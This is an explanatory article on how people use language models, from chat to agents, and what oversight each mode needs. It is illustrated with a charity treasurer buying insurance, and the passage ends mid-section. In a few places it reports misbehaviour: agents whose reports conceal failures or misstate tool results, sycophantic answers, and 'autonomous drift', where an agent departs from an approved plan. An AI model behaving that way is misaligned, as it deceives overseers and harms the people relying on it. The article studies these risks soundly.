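# How People Interact with Language Models, from Exploratory Dialogue to Agentic Workflows, and What Each Way Requires of the User

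## What using a language model involves, and what oversight means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Software companies build these models into chat programs, office applications, search tools and programs that act on a user's behalf. People work with these systems in four main ways: they talk a question through, ask for a finished output such as a summary, work in an application that runs a model in the background, or hand over a goal and leave the steps to the system. Each way leaves the person with different work, usually called human oversight.

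A model is only part of a system, though people often use the words interchangeably. The model takes in text and produces text, and some models also handle images and sound. The system also includes the software around the model, including the chat window, stored conversations, and connections to search engines, files or bank accounts. Whether an error in the model's text leads to a wrong payment depends mostly on that software.

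### From prompt to reply

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on computing with human language (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a prompt roughly as the text a user gives a model to get something useful out of it. The model processes the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

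A language model computes P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". "Charles" is a very likely next token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is probably next.

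A model with only this training just continues text, so developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Because of this second stage, called instruction tuning, the model usually answers a question instead of listing similar ones. A prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so only the text it receives differs from one user to the next.

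This loop doesn't look anything up. It produces true and false sentences by the same steps, and both may read equally well. Because the software draws each token from a range of likely ones, the same prompt can produce different replies. If a user asks twice and gets the same figure, this suggests that the model assigns the figure a high probability, but it is only weak evidence that the figure is correct.

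### Context

A language model's correct answer can come from parametric memory or from context, a distinction made in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Parametric memory is the facts that training left in the weights, and context is the text available to the model while it generates a reply. Parametric memory is enough to name the capital of France, but it will not contain the renewal premium of a particular charity, and it may well be out of date on an insurer's current terms.

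The user writes only part of the context. It usually begins with a system prompt, which the developer writes to set the model's role and tone and which the user normally never sees. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, the context also includes earlier messages and replies, documents, images, search results, descriptions of the available tools, and the reply in progress. The limit on the total is called the context window, and it is a million tokens (about three copies of *Moby-Dick*) for Anthropic's current main models and 200,000 for its others. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot, so a user who pastes in every document on file may get a worse answer than one who picks out the few relevant pages.

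When a long conversation has nearly filled the context window, the application can have the model summarise it and replace the original with the summary. This lets the conversation continue, but the summary may omit a condition the user set early on without anyone noticing. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of the next. If a reply relies on something not mentioned in the current conversation, an old note may be the reason.

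### The four parts of a prompt

*Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of 87 studies by researchers at the University of Split, breaks the user's own contribution into four components:

P(x) = I(x) ∘ C(x) ∘ D(x) ∘ O(x)

Here x is what the user supplies, and the small circle means that one piece of text follows another. I is the instruction, C the context, D the data and O the output specification. "Context" is narrower here than in the last few paragraphs, because C covers only background and constraints, whereas the context window holds all the text.

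Take the treasurer of a small charity who wants to lower its insurance costs and has three quotes to hand. A prompt might consist of:

- Instruction: "Compare these three insurance quotes."
- Context: "We are a small charity. Volunteers run a weekly lunch club in a rented hall, and the owner of the hall insists that we have public liability cover."
- Data: the text of the three quotes.
- Output specification: "Make a table of the yearly price, the excess and the main exclusions. Write 'not stated' wherever a quote leaves one out."

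(The excess is the part of any claim that the charity would pay itself.)

Not every prompt needs all four. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *Elements of a Prompt*, which lists an earlier version of the same elements, gives the example of a request to classify a restaurant comment as neutral, negative or positive. That prompt has an instruction, the comment and a cue for the output, and it works without any background. The background matters more for the treasurer. Without the sentence about the hall, the model may well favour a cheap quote that lacks the one kind of cover the charity must have, and its table would still be a fair answer to the request as written. The "not stated" rule makes a gap in a quote easier to spot, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will leave the gap empty. *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* reports more generally that structured prompts can make outputs more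 consistent, but that a person still has to judge whether they are correct.

### Tool calls and agents

Everything described so far only produces text. To fetch today's prices or send an email, the system needs a tool call, which is a structured request from the model that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take, and the model's output names an operation and fills in its inputs. In the treasurer's case, the output might name a web search and supply the words "public liability insurance small charity", and other software would then run the search.

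When the tools belong to the application, the full exchange goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model's response contains one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs them.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the results added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a response comes back without a tool call, either because there is a final answer or because something else, such as a length limit, has ended the run.

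An agent is a system that runs this loop to pursue a goal, and the model's output determines which action comes next. Nobody writes the sequence in advance. A search result might lead to a call that opens an insurer's quote form, and the form to a call that fills it in. Fifty tool calls work the same way as one, but they are harder to oversee because the result of each step goes into the context for the next, so a wrong figure from the second step can still affect the fortieth.

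The loop also has a natural place for user approval. The application sits between the request and the action, so a developer can have it hold a call until the user has seen and approved it. Some of Anthropic's tools, including web search, don't allow this because they run on the company's servers, and several searches may finish before the application receives any response. Running without approval is probably tolerable for a search but would be much less so for a payment.

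### One request in four forms

The treasurer's wish to pay less for insurance can reach a language model in any of the four ways.

- As an exploratory dialogue, the treasurer asks what makes a charity's insurance expensive and talks through which risks the charity really runs.
- As task assistance, the treasurer pastes in three quotes and asks for a comparison table.
- As tool-mediated interaction, the treasurer works in a search-and-spreadsheet assistant, where a model behind the buttons looks up policies and fills in the rows.
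- As an agentic workflow, the treasurer tells an agent to find equivalent cover for less money, and the agent obtains quotes and switches the policy.

The categories come from *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems*, which separately considers how much a system may do without being asked. A mistake in the dialogue leaves the treasurer with a wrong idea that a later conversation with a broker may correct, whereas a mistake by the agent can leave the lunch club uninsured.

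### The five duties of oversight

Definitions of oversight overlap but differ. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) limits it to monitoring and intervening, and requires that it be deliberate, with someone explicitly assigned to the role and trained for it. The EU's AI Act (text as of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A treasurer shopping for a policy needs much the same abilities, even though that use is very different from those the Act counts as high-risk, such as asylum or criminal proceedings.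 For the user of a language model, oversight consists of five duties.

Interpreting an output means working out what it means and what it leaves open. If a model's reply is that small charities often save money with a higher insurance excess, the treasurer has to notice that this is only a general statement, and that a charity with very little in reserve might be unable to pay the higher excess when it makes a claim.

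Verifying means checking an output or an action against evidence that does not come from the system's own account of it. The treasurer can verify the table by opening the insurer's policy document and finding the exclusion there. Asking the model whether it is sure does not verify anything, since the second answer comes from the same process as the first. An agent's report on its own work also needs checking against other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such reports can conceal failures, and that a model can misstate what a tool returned. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another bodily feature, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

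Approving means giving permission before a plan or a single action goes ahead. It is easy to confuse with verifying, but people often do one without the other. For example, a person can click "allow" on a policy switch without having read the policy, and the software will proceed just as it would if they had read it.

The fourth duty is to monitor the system, with the power to stop it. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as the continuing comparison of a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a performance threshold. Monitoring alone prevents nothing. To intervene, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the overseer must understand when action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer must be in a fit state to do the job (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do it properly.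 The AI Act requires a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which is harder than simply stopping it. If an agent halts after cancelling the charity's old policy but before buying the new one, the charity is worse off than if the agent had never started or had finished.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. The treasurer will have to explain the new policy to the trustees, even if the model chose it. A person can have this duty without being able to perform any of the other four. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most serious failure of badly designed oversight is that people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

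In a large organisation, several people share these duties. In the hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, radiologists read head scans with the help of a software tool that flags possible bleeding. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's performance. The charity has only the treasurer, who has had no training for the role and probably doesn't think of it as one. Mitchell and colleagues see this as normal for people who use chat programs and agents. The person who wants the job done also supervises it, and these two interests can conflict because careful supervision takes up some of the time that the system was supposed to save.

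### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, psychologists often explain it as lapsed or misdirected attention. Tiredness, workload, training and screen design can all contribute. It is the only bias the AI Act names, and the Act defines it as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier consider that definition convenient for lawyers but too simple as psychology.

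*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as a person relying on a model more than its capabilities warrant, by accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

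Writers often use "automation bias" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias as a form of overreliance. The terms are still worth separating, because automation bias is a tendency, while overreliance is conduct that can have other causes. A treasurer who skims a neat table and misses an obvious error is showing automation bias. A treasurer who mistakenly believes the model checked today's prices may read every row with care and still over-rely on it. The second treasurer needs better information about what the system did, and more attention would not help much. Delegation differs from both cases, since leaving an agent to decide how much risk the charity should carry may be overreliance even if the policy it picks turns out to be fine.

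Overreliance on language models is hard to identify. A long prose answer often has no single correct version to compare it with, and users can mistake fluent writing for reliable writing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also points to sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce agreeable answers. An answer that matches what the user already believed can seem more definitive than it is.

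Distrust can also do harm. The *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists both overreliance and under-reliance, where a person fails to trust a model that they should trust. A treasurer who dismisses a correct warning about an exclusion because these programs make things up ends up with the wrong policy too. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that a law aimed only at automation bias could push overseers towards overruling systems that were right, and that part of the harm would fall on the people whom the decisions affect.

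## The four mechanisms and the rules for telling them apart

How the treasurer should check a system's work depends on which of the four ways of working is in use, and that isn't always obvious from the screen. One chat window can hold a loose conversation about risk, a request for a table, and an instruction that takes an agent an hour to carry out. *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems*, the University of Split review that proposed the four categories, calls them interaction mechanisms and gives each one a definition, a test, and a boundary rule for cases that almost fit.

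### Definitions and boundary rules

Exploratory dialogue, which the review calls "conversational exploration and reflection", is conversation that widens the user's understanding of a problem. The user asks questions, challenges the replies and draws the conclusions. The conversation doesn't have to produce a finished output. In task assistance, the user wants a particular output, such as a summary or a piece of code, and can judge whether it is adequate. The session still consists mostly of prompts and replies.

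In tool-mediated interaction, the user mainly works with an application, while the model organises content or finds information in the background. Buttons, built-in functions and tool calls shape the session more than what the user types. In an agentic workflow, the user sets a goal and some limits, and the system plans the steps and carries them out.

| Mechanism | Test | When another category applies |
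|---|---|---|
| Exploratory dialogue | The user is exploring, making sense of something or collecting ideas, with no direct action outside the conversation | Task assistance, if the session aims at a specified output with criteria for completion |
| Task assistance | The user has a defined task, and success depends on whether the output is complete, adequate or correct | Tool-mediated interaction, if application features, controls or tool calls mainly structure the session |
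| Tool-mediated interaction | The model works inside an application whose interface, functions or tool calls mainly structure the session | Agentic workflow, if the system itself plans a sequence of actions and carries it out |
| Agentic workflow | The system pursues a goal of several steps by planning and executing actions across tools | Tool-mediated interaction, if the system only proposes steps and the user carries them out (task assistance if there are no tools) |

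An easy way to apply the rules is to start at the bottom of the table. If the system itself chooses a series of actions and carries them out, the interaction is an agentic workflow. If it doesn't, but the application structures the work more than the user's prompts do, it is tool-mediated interaction. Any other interaction is task assistance if the user has specified an output, and exploratory dialogue otherwise.

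Exploration and task assistance can be hard to tell apart. A treasurer who types "why is our premium so high, and what could we do about it?" is exploring, while one who types "list five ways to cut our premium, with the likely saving for each" is asking for task assistance. The two replies might look nearly the same, but the second treasurer asked for five savings figures and presumably means to use them, so each one needs checking.

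Three of the four tests in the review contain the word "primarily", but the review gives no way to measure it. Most of the difficult cases depend on how that word is applied.

### Two worked examples

The review describes two systems in detail. PromptChainer is a visual program for building chains of prompts, where the output of one prompt feeds into the next. The user puts each prompt in a box, connects the boxes, tests them separately and then runs the whole chain while looking at the intermediate results. Our treasurer might have one box that extracts the exclusions from each quote, another that compares them and a third that drafts a note to the trustees.

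The review classifies the chain as tool-mediated interaction because the user wrote the sequence and the interface structures the work, even though the model completes several steps without further instructions, much as an agent does. Because the work is structured this way, if the note to the trustees leaves out an exclusion, the treasurer can open the boxes and find the one that dropped it.

AutoGen is an open-source framework for building applications in which several agents, each with its own role, work on a task by messaging one another. They may also run code or use tools. The user typically sets the goal and limits, and the agents divide up the task and refine the result with little further input. The review therefore classifies AutoGen as an agentic workflow, and says such systems need clear ways for a person to intervene and stop them.

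AutoGen also shows why a system's appearance is a poor guide to its mechanism. According to the review, some frameworks of this kind let agents exchange messages with each other while the user sees a single conversation, so the treasurer could be looking at what seems to be an ordinary chatbot. Because AutoGen is a kit for developers and not a finished product, a developer could presumably use it to build something that stops for permission at every step. Its classification therefore describes how people typically use it.

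### How the researchers built and tested the categories

The categories come from 87 studies published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers searched one database, Web of Science, in July 2024 and again in January 2026, and found 8,835 records in total. After filtering by research area and language, they took the 100 most cited, the 100 most recent and the 100 most relevant records from each search. Removing duplicates left 572 abstracts, and they read the full papers for 172 of them.

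This was a reasonable way to find recurring patterns, but it can't show how common each pattern is, and the review makes no such claim. To keep out technical work on building models, the search excluded any record with words such as "training", "dataset" or "benchmark" in its topic field. That would also exclude relevant studies of interaction, such as one about training teachers to write prompts.

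One reviewer did the screening. A second independently screened 60 of the 572 abstracts, and the two agreed on 88.3% of them, or 53. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer says yes. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The review reports a kappa of 0.73, which is usually read as substantial agreement. This value implies that the reviewers would have agreed on about 57% of the abstracts by chance alone.

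But it is agreement about which papers belonged in the review. Nobody measured whether two people would assign the same system to the same mechanism. The lead author classified ten systems and the co-authors then reviewed the results, which is a weaker test than classifying them separately. All ten also came from the papers the researchers had used to develop the categories. Four are task assistance, four are tool-mediated interaction, and only one each represents exploratory dialogue (a brainstorming study) and agentic workflows (RAH, a recommendation system). AutoGen is an extra example outside the ten. The review calls the classification a preliminary check and asks for proper testing with independent raters. Until then, the boundary rules are best treated as a careful proposal.

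### Four harder cases

Suppose the treasurer asks a chatbot why insurance has become so expensive for small charities, and it runs two web searches before answering. The best label is exploratory dialogue with some tool use, or task assistance if the treasurer asked for a table of current prices. Tool-mediated interaction requires the tool calls to be the main thing structuring the session, and here the treasurer's questions structure it. The searches also change nothing outside the conversation, so they don't need to count as the direct action that the test for exploratory dialogue rules out, although a literal reading of that test would exclude any chat in which the system looked something up. The searches still matter to the treasurer, who can now check the answer against web pages.

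An assistant inside a document editor is harder to classify, and the review's examples don't show which category it belongs in. The review classifies CoAuthor, which offers a writer suggestions to accept or revise, as task assistance. It classifies SciDaSynth, which fills in tables of data from scientific papers for the user to check, as tool-mediated interaction. But both have their own interface, and in both the user reviews the model's output.

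Under the written test, the classification depends on how the user gives the instruction. If the treasurer selects a paragraph and presses a "shorten" button, the application supplies the prompt, and the interaction is tool-mediated. If the treasurer opens a side panel and types "draft a letter to the owner of the hall", it is task assistance, even though it takes place in an editor. With the button, the treasurer probably never sees the prompt, and so can't tell whether it included anything about preserving conditions and figures.

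A research agent takes one question, searches for a while and returns a report with citations. This feels like task assistance to the user, who makes one request and judges one document. But under the boundary rules it is an agentic workflow, because the system decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop searching. If a developer had fixed those steps in advance, the same report would come from a tool-mediated system, and the user might be unable to tell the difference.

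The agentic label seems right to methodical readers of the rules, but it fits awkwardly with the review's description of the user as supervising the workflow. The treasurer may have little to supervise until the report arrives, and then mostly has to check a finished document, while remembering that the agent chose which evidence to leave out.

Finally, a coding agent that shows a plan before it changes anything can fall into different categories, depending on who does the work afterwards. If the programmer reads the plan and writes the code, the boundary rule makes this tool-mediated interaction if the agent used tools, as it probably did to read the existing files, or task assistance if it used none. If the programmer approves the plan and the agent edits the files, it becomes an agentic workflow.

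Asking for approval doesn't make an agent less agentic, because it can plan and carry out a long series of actions and still wait for permission before each important one.

### Mixed systems

Most of these cases involve more than one mechanism, so the review classifies a system by the dominant form of interaction in the user's main workflow. Anyone assessing the system's risks should also report any secondary form that involves more autonomy, tool use with real consequences, or fewer requests for confirmation.

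For example, the treasurer's spreadsheet assistant might look up policies and fill in rows nearly all the time, but also have a setting that automatically renews the current policy each year. Under the rule, its category is tool-mediated interaction. The renewal takes only a few seconds a year, but it is the only feature that spends the charity's money, so leaving it out of the description would be badly misleading.

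The four categories mix two kinds of distinction. Exploratory dialogue and task assistance differ in the user's purpose, whereas tool-mediated interaction and agentic workflows are ways of arranging the software. People can have either purpose in any arrangement. For example, a treasurer could tell an agent to "find out what insurance charities like ours usually carry, and follow up anything interesting", which is exploration in purpose and an agentic workflow in structure. Two purposes and three arrangements (plain prompting, an application, an agent) make six combinations, but there are only four labels.

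The boundary rules usually give a single answer because they put structure ahead of purpose. Once the system plans and acts on its own, the session is an agentic workflow, whatever the user wanted from it. The label therefore no longer shows whether there is a specified output to check. The rules are also incomplete. The one for exploratory dialogue covers only the shift to task assistance, so if someone explores ideas through a visual interface with no output in mind, the classification again depends on what "primarily" means.

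The mixed-systems rule doesn't fix this. It doesn't specify whether the dominant form is the one with the most time, the most messages or the most important result. Also, people have to report a secondary form only when it adds risk through autonomy, tools or missing confirmations. A research agent's dominant form is the agentic workflow, so the description can omit its task-assistance side, the finished report, even though that is where the user has the most checking to do.

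Laura Colazzo, a researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, argues that interfaces for language models form a continuum, from pure conversation to increasingly visual and interactive designs built on top of it. If she is right, no natural boundary separates a chatbot with a few buttons from an application with a chat panel.

The categories can still be useful for working out where to look for errors, even if the boundaries between them are unclear. It would be sensible to record the purpose along with the label, because an overseer learns much more from "agentic workflow, producing a report that the trustees will rely on" than from "agentic workflow" alone.

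### Other ways to classify interaction

Other researchers have divided the subject differently, usually because they had a different purpose. *A Taxonomy for Human-LLM Interaction Modes* (Gao, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) focuses on interface design. It reviews 73 papers from four human-computer interaction conferences and identifies four modes: standard prompting, user interfaces, context-based interaction and agents as facilitators.

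Their user-interface mode has five subtypes, based on what the interface helps the user do. PromptMaker, for instance, gives the user separate fields for the parts of a prompt, while BotDesigner lets the user mark errors in a conversation and regenerate the faulty reply. These distinctions help a designer choose what to build but matter less for deciding what a user must oversee. Most of the context-based mode, such as supplying the model with rules or examples, would count as task assistance in the Split scheme.

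The two schemes classify two systems similarly. Gao and colleagues put PromptChainer under interfaces that support reasoning, which is close to the Split label of tool-mediated interaction, and both schemes put CoAuthor with ordinary prompting even though it is a writing tool. This is mild evidence that the categories reflect something real, though two systems is a very small sample.

Gao and colleagues also divide an interaction into four phases: planning, facilitating, iterating and testing. Testing means trying variations of a prompt and comparing the responses, which isn't a separate activity in the Split scheme. The treasurer could do this by wording the request for the comparison table in three different ways. If the excess for one quote differs between tables, at least one table is wrong, but matching figures would be only weak evidence that the tables are right.

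Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, began with what people had typed. They analysed 1,193 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and asked of each message what the user wanted from the system. The result, known as TUNA, has three levels, with 57 types of request grouped into 14 strategies and six modes. Four of the modes cover practical goals:

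- finding information
- processing it
- getting guidance on a procedure or having the system carry it out
- creating or changing content

The other two are social interaction, such as greetings, and "meta-conversation", in which the user manages the system by giving it a role or correcting its last answer. The Split scheme has no category for meta-conversation, although correcting a system is a large part of overseeing it.

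TUNA also allows a single message to have several labels. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which adapts TUNA to simulate users for training language models, includes a "compound request" setting on the grounds that real users regularly combine two to four modes in one message. If so, a single label for a whole session will often leave something out.

Shelby and colleagues built their scheme on 899 of the conversations and then tested it on the remaining 294. All 1,247 user messages in the second group fitted without any new modes or strategies. However, the first author did the labelling, and the team didn't calculate a formal measure of agreement between raters at the development stage. The test therefore shows that the categories cover this sort of conversation, but not whether other people would apply them in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that some boundaries are subjective, such as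 the one between asking for an example and asking for creative writing.

TUNA separates guidance, where the user wants to know how to do something, from execution, where the user wants the system to do it. *Mind2Dialogue* describes guidance as leaving the user to carry out the procedure. Split's rule for agentic workflows also depends on who carries out the steps. Two groups with different aims and evidence both drew this distinction, so it is probably the firmest boundary in the scheme.

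*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a classification for lawyers that cuts across all of these. It sorts interactions into three categories by how the user's plan relates to what the agent does. In one, the user keeps step-by-step control and treats the system only as a tool. In another, called "autonomous drift", the agent changes its intermediate goals or makes unvetted tool calls without confirming them with the user. If two agents receive the same approved plan for switching the charity's policy, and one follows it while the other decides halfway through to reduce the cover, both are agentic workflows under the Split rules, but only the second has drifted. Someone has to check what the agent did to notice the drift, because it can't be seen in the product's design.

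### How usage divides

The companies with the best data on how people use language models sort that use into their own categories, so their figures show only indirectly how much of it falls under each mechanism.

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, and doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task. Expressing covers messages that share views or feelings without seeking information or action. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that in OpenAI's large 2025 study, 49% of messages were asking and 40% were doing, which leaves about 11% for expressing. Among messages sent for work, 56% were doing.

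More recent figures suggest a wider gap between work and private life. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Asking remains the largest category outside work. The 2025 figures imply a smaller ratio of about 1.7. If a little over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, as UNU reports, then about a third of those must have been doing, compared with 56% at work. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough.

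Asking is a broader category than exploratory dialogue because it also includes quick factual questions. Doing is close to task assistance. We can't learn much about agents from either figure, because the data cover individual ChatGPT accounts and exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work.

Anthropic divides use of its Claude models into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation when the user wants a task completed with little or no further input. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives as examples "translate this document" and a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual. In an earlier edition, Anthropic describes augmentation as use in which the user learns something, works on a task over several rounds or gets feedback.

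Conversations on the Claude.ai website have stayed split roughly evenly between augmentation and automation. Anthropic (2026) found that 52% were augmentation and 45% were automation in November 2025. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports an augmentation share of 53% in February 2026, a change too small to mean much. Automation is much more common when businesses connect their own software directly to the model, making up 77% of uses in Anthropic's September 2025 report.

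Automation doesn't always mean agents. Anthropic counts a request to translate a document as automation, but under the Split rules it is plain task assistance. Augmentation is just as mixed, since it covers both a conversation about how insurance works and several rounds of work on a letter. The Anthropic figures measure how much the user contributes, not whether the system planned its own steps.

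The June 2026 report found that 93% of conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, produced some identifiable output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. The type of output still doesn't identify the mechanism, because people can get the same output in very different ways. Among conversations that produced a blog post, the median in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

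The best evidence on agents concerns Codex, and its share of use depends heavily on whether one counts people or text. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026) reports that Codex produced 16.5% of all the output tokens that individuals received from Codex and ChatGPT together, compared with 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff.

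So a very small group of individuals accounts for about a sixth of the text. An agent can work for minutes or hours on one request, as OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) points out, and it produces tokens the whole time, which helps explain the large share. The figures show how many people use Codex and how much it writes, but not how its users divide up their work, so they don't support Vaughan's conclusion that most individual Codex users still send short requests and wait for the answers.

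## How much the system may do without asking

Two charities could tell the same agent to find cheaper insurance. One treasurer might approve every form before the agent submits it, while the other hears nothing until the new policy arrives. Both sessions are agentic workflows, but they differ in autonomy level, which is how far the developers designed the system to act without the user's involvement, regardless of what it is capable of.

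How much a system may do without asking doesn't depend on which of the four mechanisms it uses, even though agents act and chatbots mostly talk. An agent can stop to ask permission before every step, while a very simple system, such as the spreadsheet assistant's yearly renewal setting, can run for years with nobody watching.

### Four levels

*Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* therefore gives autonomy its own scale, with four levels:

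- **Advisory:** the system suggests or explains, and the user carries out anything that follows.
- **Guided execution:** the system leads the user through set stages or does part of the work, but the user confirms each consequential action.
- **Delegated execution:** the system runs code, calls tools or operates other applications within limits. The user supervises without confirming every step.
- **High-autonomy execution:** the system plans its own subgoals, adapts as it goes and carries out a long series of actions with very little involvement from the user.

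Each boundary on this scale depends on something different. Guided systems differ from advisory ones in having set stages, delegated systems differ from guided ones in not asking for confirmation, and systems at the top level plan for themselves. The renewal setting therefore counts only as delegated execution, even though no person is involved, because it doesn't plan anything. An agent that plans the whole switch of policy but waits for a yes before each consequential action is only guided. The review doesn't define "consequential", so developers must decide which actions need confirmation. Requesting a quote, for instance, may mean giving an insurer the charity's claims history, even though the request looks harmless.

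The review's main text also describes systems at the top level, high autonomy, as coordinating several agents, but under its table of decision rules a single agent can qualify. The table is probably the better guide, since the number of agents has little to do with how much the user can see or stop.

The levels help testers decide what to test. For an advisory system, the review suggests testing whether people understand the advice and can reject it. In guided execution, the quality of the checkpoints matters more. At higher levels, testers should also look at audit trails, whether interrupting the system really works, and how well it recovers from a failure.

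### The grid

The table below has sixteen cells, one for each combination of the four mechanisms and four levels. Split places the named systems in their cells. The entries "possible" and "ruled out" come from applying the review's rules to the cells it left empty.

| | Advisory | Guided | Delegated | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory dialogue | Brainstorming study | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
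| Task assistance | Interview-script generator | CoAuthor, iTutor, test-driven code generator | Possible | Ruled out |
| Tool-mediated interaction | Possible | PromptChainer | CoVis, SciDaSynth, phone-control system | Ruled out |
| Agentic workflow | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | RAH, AutoGen |

(iTutor guides older adults through smartphone tasks, CoVis turns a conversation into charts, and the phone-control system converts spoken-style instructions into actions on a phone's screen.)

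Five of the ten empty cells are ruled out by definition. Exploratory dialogue excludes direct action outside the conversation, so it can't be delegated or highly autonomous. Task assistance and tool-mediated interaction can't be highly autonomous either, because a system that plans and carries out its own steps counts as an agentic workflow. An agentic workflow can't be advisory, because it has to act.

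The other five cells are empty only because the sample is small. A chatbot that takes the treasurer through a fixed series of questions about risk would be exploratory and guided. One that runs a short program to add up the premiums would be task assistance with delegated execution, and a panel that only highlights missing exclusions would be tool-mediated and advisory. The agent that waits for approval before each consequential action belongs in the guided cell of the bottom row. An agent in the delegated cell of that row would have to plan, but only briefly, since the rules reserve "extended" self-directed planning for the top level.

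The filled cells run roughly along a diagonal. Among these eleven systems, each mechanism appears with only one or two neighbouring autonomy levels, so the sample is weak evidence that the two dimensions are independent. The argument for separating them depends on systems like the agent that keeps asking, which people can easily build but the researchers didn't include.

Some placements are also debatable. The review puts CoAuthor under guided execution, even though a tool that only makes suggestions sounds advisory. Putting SciDaSynth under delegated execution is easier to defend, because the user checks its tables only after it has filled them in.

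### Older scales of automation

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely. At the first level, a person makes and carries out every decision. At the tenth, the computer acts alone and informs the person only if it decides to, according to Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*.

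Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that a single number leaves out too much, because a system can automate four functions to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A research agent automates nearly all of the gathering and analysis but may leave every decision about what to do next to the user. The renewal setting gathers no information but pays automatically. An overall score in the middle of the scale would describe neither system accurately.

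The level can also change from one task to the next. Hasan and colleagues write autonomy as a function:

autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern)

The collaboration pattern covers who works with whom and how they reach decisions. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, several agents help a person draw up the requirements for a piece of software. While one agent drafts the requirements, the developer and quality-assurance agents only make suggestions, so they are at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. When the work moves on to ranking the requirements, the same two agents rise to level 2 because they produce their own lists, which feed directly into the result. The paper leaves the details of f to future work, so for now the formula only lists influences and can't produce a level by itself. It still suggests that a label such as "level 2 agent" is incomplete unless it also names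 the task.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do and names them after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To compare them, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. It can browse the web, run code, write documents and click around the screen. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

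As an operator, the user does the planning and the agent assists. It might suggest search terms when the user opens a browser, summarise a report at the press of a button, or complete lines of code while the user works on a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion.

A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps handing over the reading but keeping the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, the user decides whether it's worth getting. Both write in a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time, for example if it starts inventing references.

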